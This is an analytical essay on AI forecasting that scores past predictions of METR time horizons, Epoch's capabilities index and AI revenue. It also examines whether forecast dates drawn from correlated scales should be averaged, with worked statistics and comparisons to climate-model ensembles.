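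METR's own staff expected much the same as Cotra had in January, so building the measure apparently didn't help them predict it. *Best METR time horizons in 2026*, a prediction-market page, includes a rough poll of about a dozen of them. On average, they gave a 68% chance that the horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026 and a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours. Interpolating between those answers gives a median of about 22 hours.

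In January, Cotra also forecast an ECI of 169 by the end of the year. The best score was then 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so the forecast almost exactly extended the trend. GPT-6 Astra had reached 166 by October. At Epoch AI's current rate of 14 points a year, the best score should end the year at about 169.

The index forecast looks better than the horizon forecast, but the difference is small. At 5 ECI points per doubling, the horizon forecast's miss of 0.7 doublings is equivalent to just under 4 ECI points. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for the best models of mid-2026 extend about 3 points in each direction. Refitting the index also changes scores, and Gemini 3 Pro's has dropped from 154 in January to 153 now. Horizon estimates are even less certain, because the error in human timings that ErnestScribbler considered could shift them by more than the factor of 1.7 by which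 Cotra missed.

Forecasting the horizon through the index might have worked better than forecasting it directly. Cotra expected the index to rise 15 points and the horizon to double 2.3 times, which implies 6.5 points per doubling. Donahue's table of recent models suggests about the same rate. Under Epoch AI's rule of 5 points per doubling, the same index forecast would have implied three doublings and a horizon of 39 hours, almost exactly METR's November figure. However, this improvement depends on having chosen the right conversion in advance.

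### Predicting one model's horizon from its index score

That approach has done less well for individual models. Aigazine's *Epoch data shows Gemini 3 Pro leads with 4.9-hour time horizon* reports predictions that Epoch AI made from the ECI in December 2025. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistical consultant's post, made similar predictions for two Anthropic models in spring 2026. In both cases, index and horizon looked very closely related, with an R² of 0.92 for the ECI and above 0.99 for the AECI at 50% success.

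| Model | Success rate | Predicted horizon | Measured horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 4.9 hours | 3.7 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50% | 2.6 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 50% | 40.3 hours | 17.4 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 80% | 5.5 hours | 3.1 hours |

(The Mythos measurements come from Malo and colleagues, who give only the model's release month, but it is almost certainly Mythos.)

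Epoch AI's method ranked Gemini 3 Pro well ahead of Opus 4.5, but METR found the opposite. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 was wide enough to include the prediction of 2.6 hours. The results behind that interval were also odd. A commenter on *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* pointed out that the model solved a quarter of the two-to-four-hour tasks but about half of the four-to-sixteen-hour tasks.

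For Mythos, only the 80% figure is a fair test, and the prediction for it was 0.8 doublings too high. Donahue's estimate from public benchmarks was much closer. Misses of nearly a doubling in both directions suggest that an index score can estimate a single model's horizon to within three or four months of progress. That accuracy is useful for a distant milestone but poor for one expected next year.

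### The steep curve in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* included a chart on which each doubling of the 80% horizon took less time than the last, with the horizon reaching four hours at the end of 2025. In August 2025, METR gave GPT-5 an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, with a 95% interval from 8 to 65 minutes. The horizon would have had to grow nearly tenfold in under five months to reach four hours on schedule. One commenter called this strong evidence against the model behind the chart's line.

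One of the scenario's forecasters replied that the line was a simplified version of the model, and that GPT-5 didn't strongly contradict the model's path to a superhuman coder in March 2027. This was a reasonable correction, but a forecast is hard to score when the published chart differs from the real model.

The line's forecast looks more accurate now than it did then. On METR's newer tasks, GPT-5's 80% horizon was about half an hour and the April 2026 model's was 3.1 hours, a doubling about every three months. At that pace, AI would have passed four hours around the end of May 2026, five months behind the line, which is a much shorter delay than most people would have guessed from GPT-5.

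That still doesn't confirm the curve's shape, because a constant doubling time of three months fits those two measurements just as well. The forecast was clearly too fast on SWE-bench Verified. It predicted a score of 85% by the end of August 2025, but the best score was about 75% then and only 80.9% in December.

### Mostly too low, with exceptions

Most scored forecasts of AI have underestimated how fast it would progress. In October 2026, Todd scored eighteen months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and superforecasters (people with excellent records on other questions) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

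Forecasts by people who follow AI closely had more mixed results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 forecasters who predicted, around the end of 2024, the scores on five benchmarks a year later. The median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath (40% forecast, 40.7% actual) and METR's RE-Bench (1.1 forecast, 1.13 actual). It was too low on Cybench (62% forecast, 82% actual) and on OSWorld, which tests computer use (60% forecast, 72.6% actual). It was too high on SWE-bench Verified, at 88%.

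The forecasters did far worse on revenue, even though money has a clearer unit than an index score. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The error was partly due to the survey, which gave them an outdated starting value of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. But even tripling the correct value would have given only about $19 billion. Revenue forecasts matter for AI timelines because the AI Futures Project now uses revenue as one way to set its threshold.

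Moving every date earlier would have improved most of these forecasts, but it would have made the SWE-bench forecasts worse. It would also have made the steep curve in *AI 2027* less accurate at the end of 2025.

### Too few tests to set weights

Effective compute has no comparable record of past forecasts. The closest is in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), which describes an earlier expectation that progress in 2026 would be a bit slower than in 2025, measured in effective compute or something like the ECI, and a later expectation that it would be a decent amount faster. Neither can be checked directly in effective compute. The best ECI score rose by 12.4 points in the year to December 2025 and by 7.4 in the next six months, a slightly faster pace, but an uncertainty of 2 or 3 points in each score is enough to hide the difference.

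If forecasters had a long record for each scale, they could give more weight to the scales with smaller errors. The usual rule is to weight each forecast by the inverse of its error variance (the average squared error). Suppose forecasters have scored five independent yearly forecasts on each of two equally good scales. If the errors follow a bell curve, luck alone would give one scale at least 77% of the weight about one time in five. The index and the time horizon have only one year of matched forecasts, and that year isn't over.

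The two forecast misses after 2024 aren't independent, because reasoning models pushed results on both scales above their old trends. The misses are closer to one piece of evidence than two, and they are little help in judging which scale will give better forecasts after the next unexpected change.

The targets were also close to what AI could already do. Cotra's horizon forecast covered 2.3 doublings, and over that range constant and shrinking doubling times give nearly the same date. A forecaster could predict every year-end figure well and still be wrong by years about a milestone fifteen doublings away.

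Different tasks can also give very different results at the same moment. A writer at Redwood Research had expected the 50% horizon on large programming tasks with easily checked results to be about 4 times METR's figure. It now seems to be about 20 times, and the writer considers more than 100 times plausible. That is an error of at least two doublings in estimating current capability, before adding any error from forecasting.

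None of the scored forecasts tested what score on a scale would correspond to a milestone. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030 predicted faster progress on benchmarks than the others, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Some people with long timelines also expect rapid progress on benchmarks but think it means less. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* (2026) asked whether some SWE-bench score or time horizon would mark the point at which AI could fully take over software engineering. Checking year-end scores can't answer that question, even over many years.

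## Whether the dates should be averaged

Averaging the dates would probably add little accuracy. The case for it is that no scale has a long enough record to show that it is the most reliable, and averaging usually makes forecasts more accurate. But it does so only to the extent that their errors differ, and dates based on the time horizon, the composite index and effective compute probably share most of their errors. If the dates are for different milestones, their average doesn't estimate when any of them will be reached.

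### The case for combining forecasts

In 1906, the statistician Francis Galton visited a competition where people guessed the weight of an ox. The middle guess of the 787 was within nine pounds of the true weight, because guesses that were too high roughly balanced those that were too low. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than fifty years of research on this effect, much of which builds on a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger.

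Bates and Granger worked out how to weight two forecasts. Suppose that neither is biased, that their errors have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and that the errors have a correlation of ρ. The combined error varies least when the first forecast has the weight

w₁ = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

and the second has the rest. If one forecast is typically off by a year, the other by two years, and the errors are independent, the better forecast gets 80% of the weight. The combination is then typically off by 0.9 years, which is better than either forecast alone. At a correlation of 0.5, the worse forecast gets no weight at all. At 0.8 its weight is −33%, which is less absurd than it looks. When both forecasts miss in the same direction and the worse one misses by more, the truth lies beyond the better one.

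These weights depend heavily on a correlation that forecasters can rarely estimate well. Equal weights need no estimate, and they are surprisingly hard to beat, which Stock and Watson named the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004 (*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, 2015). In the M4 competition, which tested forecasting methods on 100,000 data series, a plain average of several methods came third on the yearly series. The usual explanation, which *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) credits to Smith and Wallis, is that when the best weights are nearly equal, errors in estimating them reduce accuracy more than the right weights would improve it. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) adds that uncertainty in the underlying models can matter more than even large differences between the weights.

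The index and the time horizon have only one year of matched forecasts, so weights based on their track records would mostly reflect luck. This favors giving the AI dates equal weight in an average.

Another argument for combining is that forecasting models fail in different ways when a trend breaks, so a mixture is safer than any one of them. But errors cancel only when forecasts fall on opposite sides of the truth. After reasoning models arrived in 2024, extrapolating the old trend gave dates for GPT-5's results that were about 15 months too late on the index and 19 months too late on the time horizon, so their average would have been 17 months late. Bates and Granger advised forecasters to correct any known bias before combining, according to *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), but AI forecasters don't yet have enough results to know how large that correction should be.

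### How much three related dates are worth

Suppose each of three forecasts has an error with variance σ², and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average contains three variances and three covariances, with each covariance counted twice:

variance of the average = (3σ² + 6ρσ²) / 9 = σ²(1 + 2ρ) / 3

Averaging three forecasts that each have a standard deviation of two years reduces the standard deviation by about ten months, to 1.2 years, if their errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging reduces it by less than two months, to 1.9 years.

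Adding more scales would hardly help. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of related sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones, and that this number often has a very low limit, however many sources are added. At a correlation of 0.8, three forecasts are worth 3/2.6, or about 1.15, independent ones. An unlimited number would be worth only 1.25, and their average would still have a standard deviation of 1.8 years.

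Nobody has measured the correlation between dates from these scales, so 0.8 is only an illustration, but there are good reasons to expect it to be high. The scales mostly describe the same AI models. The index and the time horizon both reward programming skill, and the three metrics on which Epoch AI found a speed-up all focus on programming and mathematics. Ho and colleagues fitted their conversion to METR's measurements, so using it to convert a threshold to the index carries over any error in those measurements. Researchers infer the efficiency part of effective compute from performance, and a compute date can even be the index date in other units. If newer tests exaggerated the speed-up of 2024, they probably did so on more than one scale. A chip shortage or a deliberate pause would also delay the milestone on every scale.

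Some errors are separate. METR's human timings affect the index only through the conversion, and two forecasters may fit their trends to different years or choose different thresholds. These choices can change the dates a lot, so the correlation may be well below 0.8 when different people make the forecasts.

### Does agreement raise confidence?

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that several independent trends can be checked against one another: the growth of compute, the speed at which models exhaust benchmarks, and the lengthening time horizon. They write that confidence should rise when these trends converge and fall when they diverge.

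These trends are not independent, so close agreement among their dates is weaker evidence of accuracy than it would otherwise be. If the errors were independent and had a standard deviation of two years, three dates would typically have a spread (the sample standard deviation) of about two years. Close agreement would then be mildly surprising and would suggest that the errors were smaller than expected. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the typical spread is only 0.9 years, so a forecaster should expect three dates within a year or so of each other even if all of them are off by two years.

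Sarma and colleagues apply a stricter standard to AI companies, warning that the companies' forecasts and investments reinforce each other and so don't count as independent confirmation. The same caution seems right for trends that share models and conversions.

Suppose three scales date a milestone to the start of 2027, 2028 and 2032. If their errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of two years, the dates would be at least this far apart about 17% of the time. If the errors instead had a correlation of 0.8, this would happen about once in 6,000 times. A forecaster who believes the errors are that closely correlated should therefore doubt that these are three noisy estimates of the same date. The dates much more likely rest on different growth rates, curve shapes or milestones, and averaging them would hide that difference.

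### Averaging dates, growth rates or probabilities

"Averaging" can mean at least three calculations. Suppose the forecasts for 2027, 2028 and 2032 were all made at the start of 2026 and measure progress from the same model to the same threshold.

| What the forecaster averages | Result |
|---|---|
| Dates | Start of 2029 |
| Growth rates | October 2027 |
| Probabilities | Centre at the start of 2029, standard deviation of 2.9 years |

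The waits are one, two and six years, which average three years. To average growth rates instead, the forecaster uses the share of the distance to the milestone covered each year, which is all, half or a sixth. These rates average 5/9 of the distance a year, giving a wait of 1.8 years. Unless all the rates are equal, averaging rates gives an earlier date than averaging waits, because the fastest forecast has the most influence on the average rate and the slowest has the most influence on the average wait.

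The choice of average matters less when the forecasts are closer together. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6, doubling times of 7, 4 and 5.2 months give a one-month time horizon in April 2028, May 2027 and October 2027. Averaging either the dates or the doubling times gives October 2027, while averaging the number of doublings per month gives September. A forecaster who reports "the average trend" should say which quantity they averaged.

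Pooling probabilities keeps the most information. The forecaster takes the probability that each forecast assigns to each year and averages those. Wang and colleagues give the variance of the result, which for equal weights is:

pooled variance = average variance within the forecasts + variance between their centres

With two-year standard deviations, the first part is 4. The centres are 2 years below, 1 year below and 3 years above their mean, so the second part is (4 + 1 + 9)/3, or 4.7. The total is 8.7, and its square root is 2.9 years.

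The mean date of 2029 leaves all of this out. It also falls in a gap between two forecasts that expect the milestone sooner and one that expects it much later. The difference matters most for late dates. If the forecasts are roughly bell-shaped, the pool gives about an 11% chance that the milestone arrives after the start of 2033. A single forecast centred on 2029 with a two-year standard deviation gives about 2%. (A real forecast for 2027 would have to be lopsided, since a bell curve that wide would put almost a third of its probability before 2026. The variance formula holds for any shape.)

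Another method averages the forecasts at each percentile, such as the 10% date, the median and the 90% date. In this example it keeps the two-year spread and moves the centre to 2029, so it hides the disagreement as much as averaging the dates does. Some researchers still prefer it because a pool can be too wide even when every forecast in it has the right width. But if the individual forecasts are overconfident, the pool's extra width is an advantage. Too few long-range AI forecasts can be checked so far to show which problem is more common.

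The better method depends on why the forecasts differ. If each is a noisy estimate of the same trend, averaging the dates makes sense. If each assumes a different future and only one can be right, pooling the forecasts makes more sense, because the combined forecast still includes every future.

### When the dates are not estimates of the same thing

AI cannot reach a one-month horizon at 80% success before it reaches one at 50%. If the horizon doubles every four months from GPT-6 Astra's level, AI would reach the 50% milestone in June 2027 and the 80% milestone in April 2028. The average of these dates is November 2027, five months after the first milestone and five months before the second. Reporting only the average would leave out the forecast that AI will take ten months to improve from 50% to 80% reliability at this horizon.

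The argument for averaging is that people often care about something vaguer than any threshold, such as when AI will transform software work. Each threshold is an imperfect stand-in for that event, and nobody knows which is closest. This argument is reasonable if the thresholds could plausibly be reached either before or after the event. But if all of them are easier to reach than the event, as may be true of tests with checkable answers, the average date will be too early.

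Forecasters can sometimes adjust the dates before combining them. In December 2025, Kokotajlo estimated that a Superhuman AI Researcher would come about a year after Automated Coder. Kwa's 2032 date is for something closer to the researcher, so a forecaster could subtract a year from it before combining it with Kokotajlo's date for Automated Coder. Bates and Granger recommended the same kind of correction for bias, although this one rests on one person's judgement.

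A similar dispute arises when two forecasts each assume a straight-line trend, but on scales related by a curve. At most one of the trends can be straight, so an average of the dates matches neither forecaster's account of progress. But both accounts may be wrong, and then the average can do well. For a milestone fifteen doublings away, steady four-month doublings gave 60 months, and doublings that each take 10% less time than the last gave 32. The average is 46. If each doubling instead takes 5% less time than the last, the milestone arrives in 43 months, so the average is off by 3 months and the two forecasts by 17 and 11. If one of the original forecasts is exactly right, the average is off by 14 months.

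Only one scale can be linear. A forecaster can still average the dates, but should therefore have some reason to think the truth lies between the two curves.

### How climate scientists combine related models

Climate scientists have argued over a similar problem for years. They often average the projections of models built by different research centres, treating the models as equally credible. Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019) point out in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* that these centres share ideas, data and even sections of code. Seemingly different models can therefore have the same biases, so agreement between them may not mean that a result is robust.

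*ClimateSet* (2023) gives an example: ACCESS-CM2 uses the same atmospheric model as the HadGEM3 family. It also notes that one climate model contributes up to 97 simulations while others contribute one, so a plain average of simulations would give some models far more weight. AI dates have the same problem on a smaller scale. The eight projections of a one-month horizon from Opus 4.6 include three based on compute, only because Ho and colleagues found three suitable families of Llama models. Averaging all eight would give compute extra weight for no good reason.

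Removing duplicates is difficult because related models can have different names. *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (Jiang, Shi and Raftery, 2026) grouped 51 simulations into 37 models by name, so that no model would gain influence by running more often. But its list still treats ACCESS-CM2 and two versions of HadGEM3 as separate models. Abramowitz and colleagues describe two ways to detect such relationships. The first is to trace which components the models share, and a study by Boé found that sharing even one component brought results measurably closer together. The second is to compare the models' output, although two models can produce similar output for different reasons.

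Models should also agree where observations settle the matter, and Abramowitz and colleagues want independence only where the data leave room for error. By that standard, it is not a problem that the ECI and the time horizon both rank GPT-5 above GPT-4. Independence matters for the threshold and for the shape of the curve beyond today's AI models, and the AI scales provide little independent evidence about either.

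The main alternative to equal weights is to weight models by how well they fit past observations. When the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) used climate models to help estimate how much warming each tonne of carbon dioxide causes, it excluded those it judged extreme and weighted the others equally. Jiang and colleagues instead weighted all 37 models by their fit to observed temperatures. They got a higher average and a narrower range, though the two ranges overlap substantially. Their method also did well on data they hadn't used to set the weights.

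Abramowitz and colleagues cite a study in which choosing climate models by performance alone, ignoring the parts they share, could give a worse average than choosing at random. *How climate projections change with different model subsets*, from the ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes, reports that optimising a set of models for one variable made its estimates of other variables worse and its uncertainty too narrow. *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026) describes equal weighting as still the prevailing practice despite growing evidence against it, and reports no consensus on how observations should constrain projections in general.

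Because future emissions depend on human choices, climate scientists publish separate projections for high and low emissions instead of averaging them. The equivalent for AI would be to report both dates that Whitfill and colleagues gave for a one-month horizon, 2029 if past trends continue and 2033 if growth in compute slows. The average, 2031, is not the date they projected for either scenario.

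AI forecasters have a weaker basis for choosing weights than climate scientists do. Climate models predict the same quantities in the same units, and scientists can compare them with a long record of temperatures. AI forecasters have a shorter record, and they also have to decide what value on each scale counts as the milestone.

### How AI forecasters have combined dates

Cotra's report on biological anchors combined several thresholds on one scale. According to Epoch AI's 2023 review of AI timelines, estimates of the compute needed ranged from about 10²⁴ operations, at the low end of an estimate based on a human lifetime, to 10⁵², at the high end of one based on evolution. Cotra weighted each approach, pooled them into one distribution, and projected when companies could afford that much compute. Averaging the raw numbers would have been useless because 10⁵², even with a 1% weight, would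 have pulled the average up to 10⁵⁰.

Epoch AI's review combined whole forecasts. Its staff weighted five models and five sets of judgements by how much they trusted each one, giving Cotra's model half the weight among the models. Epoch averaged the models' probabilities and got a median date of 2089. For the judgements, it took the geometric mean of the odds and got a median of 2045.

Forecasts can be combined by taking the geometric mean of their odds. This method turns each probability p into odds of p/(1 − p), averages the logarithms of the odds, and converts the result back into a probability. For two forecasts of 1% and 50%, it gives 9%, while the ordinary average is 25.5%. The choice of method barely matters when forecasts are close together. In *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a group of experienced forecasters combined their estimates in several ways, and each gave a 30% or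 31% chance of human-level AI by 2030.

Epoch's five models were much further apart, and the review warns that the results depended on the weights and even more on the method of combining. If we average the median dates, one extreme date can distort the result. One model had a weight of only 3% but a median after the year 3000. Counting "after 3000" as 3000 and "after 2100" as 2100, the weighted average is 2102 with that model and 2074 without it. If we instead combine the probabilities in Epoch's table, one staff member's weights give a median around 2070 and another's give one after 2100.

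Two other problems would have remained under any method. Epoch warned that the definition of the milestone differed between forecasts. The forecasts also overlapped, since one group included Cotra's model and the other included Cotra's personal forecast, which was derived from it. Epoch at least kept the groups separate. *Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen, 1987) studied this situation, in which experts' opinions depend on each other because they share information.

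The earliest median among the ten forecasts was 2039. An average with positive weights can't be earlier than its earliest input, so if AI of this kind arrives around 2030, no such average of these medians could have given the right date.

### Alternatives to an equal average

One alternative is to weight each scale by its relevance to the milestone. The time horizon should get a high weight for milestones involving long coding tasks with checkable answers, and a low weight for those involving research judgement. Kwa in effect gave the time horizon zero weight when he left it out of his METR model because he considered it too poorly defined.

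Relevance is a better reason for unequal weights than a one-year record, but it leaves a lot to judgement. With weights of 60%, 30% and 10% on the forecasts for 2027, 2028 and 2032, the average falls in late 2027. Reversing the weights moves it to spring 2030. Even a relevant scale may need adjusting. Redwood Research estimates that time horizons are about 20 times longer on some large, easily checked programming tasks than on METR's tasks, a difference of more than four doublings within software alone.

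A joint statistical model deals with the overlap directly. Such a model might treat every measurement as a product of the same few skills:

measurement of model i on scale m = a + bG + dS + error

G is the model's general capability, S is its coding skill, and a, b and d differ from scale to scale. The forecaster projects G and S once and uses that projection to find the date on every scale. Winkler's *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (1981) developed the basic theory for combining forecasts with related errors. If the errors follow bell curves, the theory gives the same weights that Bates and Granger found.

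Suppose the index and compute both date a milestone to the start of 2027, but the compute date is only the index date converted to other units. The time horizon gives the start of 2032, with an independent error of the same size. Averaging the three dates equally gives September 2028 because it counts the index twice, whereas a joint model would count it once and give the middle of 2029.

A joint model needs more data than anyone has. By spring 2026, only about twenty AI models had both an index score and a time horizon, and nobody observes effective compute directly. Winkler's result is also quite sensitive to the correlations the forecaster assumes, and forecasters couldn't use the model to tell which scale will stay linear. Bayesian model averaging, which Jiang and colleagues used for the climate, could in principle weight the candidate curves by their fit. But curves with steady and shrinking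 doubling times fit the existing data about equally well, so the weights would stay close to the forecaster's initial beliefs. Wang and colleagues add that the method assumes one of the candidates is true, which is doubtful here.

The remaining option is to report the dates separately, each with its threshold, growth rate and starting model, so that a reader who rejects one assumption can discard the dates that depend on it. Lifland and colleagues did something like this in November 2026, when they listed dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher from several methods. The dates ranged from February 2027 to mid-2028.

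Sarma and colleagues also advise against treating forecasts as independent points to average. They sort forecasters by their view of progress. Some expect larger versions of current systems to be enough, others think new methods will be needed, and others doubt that capable AI will quickly transform the economy. They suggest testing plans against each view and agreeing in advance on signs that would prompt a change of plan, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks.

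Separate dates are less convenient for people who set budgets or compare risks, because those decisions often need a single probability. Readers who get only a list may also average the dates in their heads, less carefully than the forecaster would have. For these readers, a pooled distribution is the most defensible summary, provided that the forecaster has matched the milestones, removed the duplicates and published the separate dates beside it.
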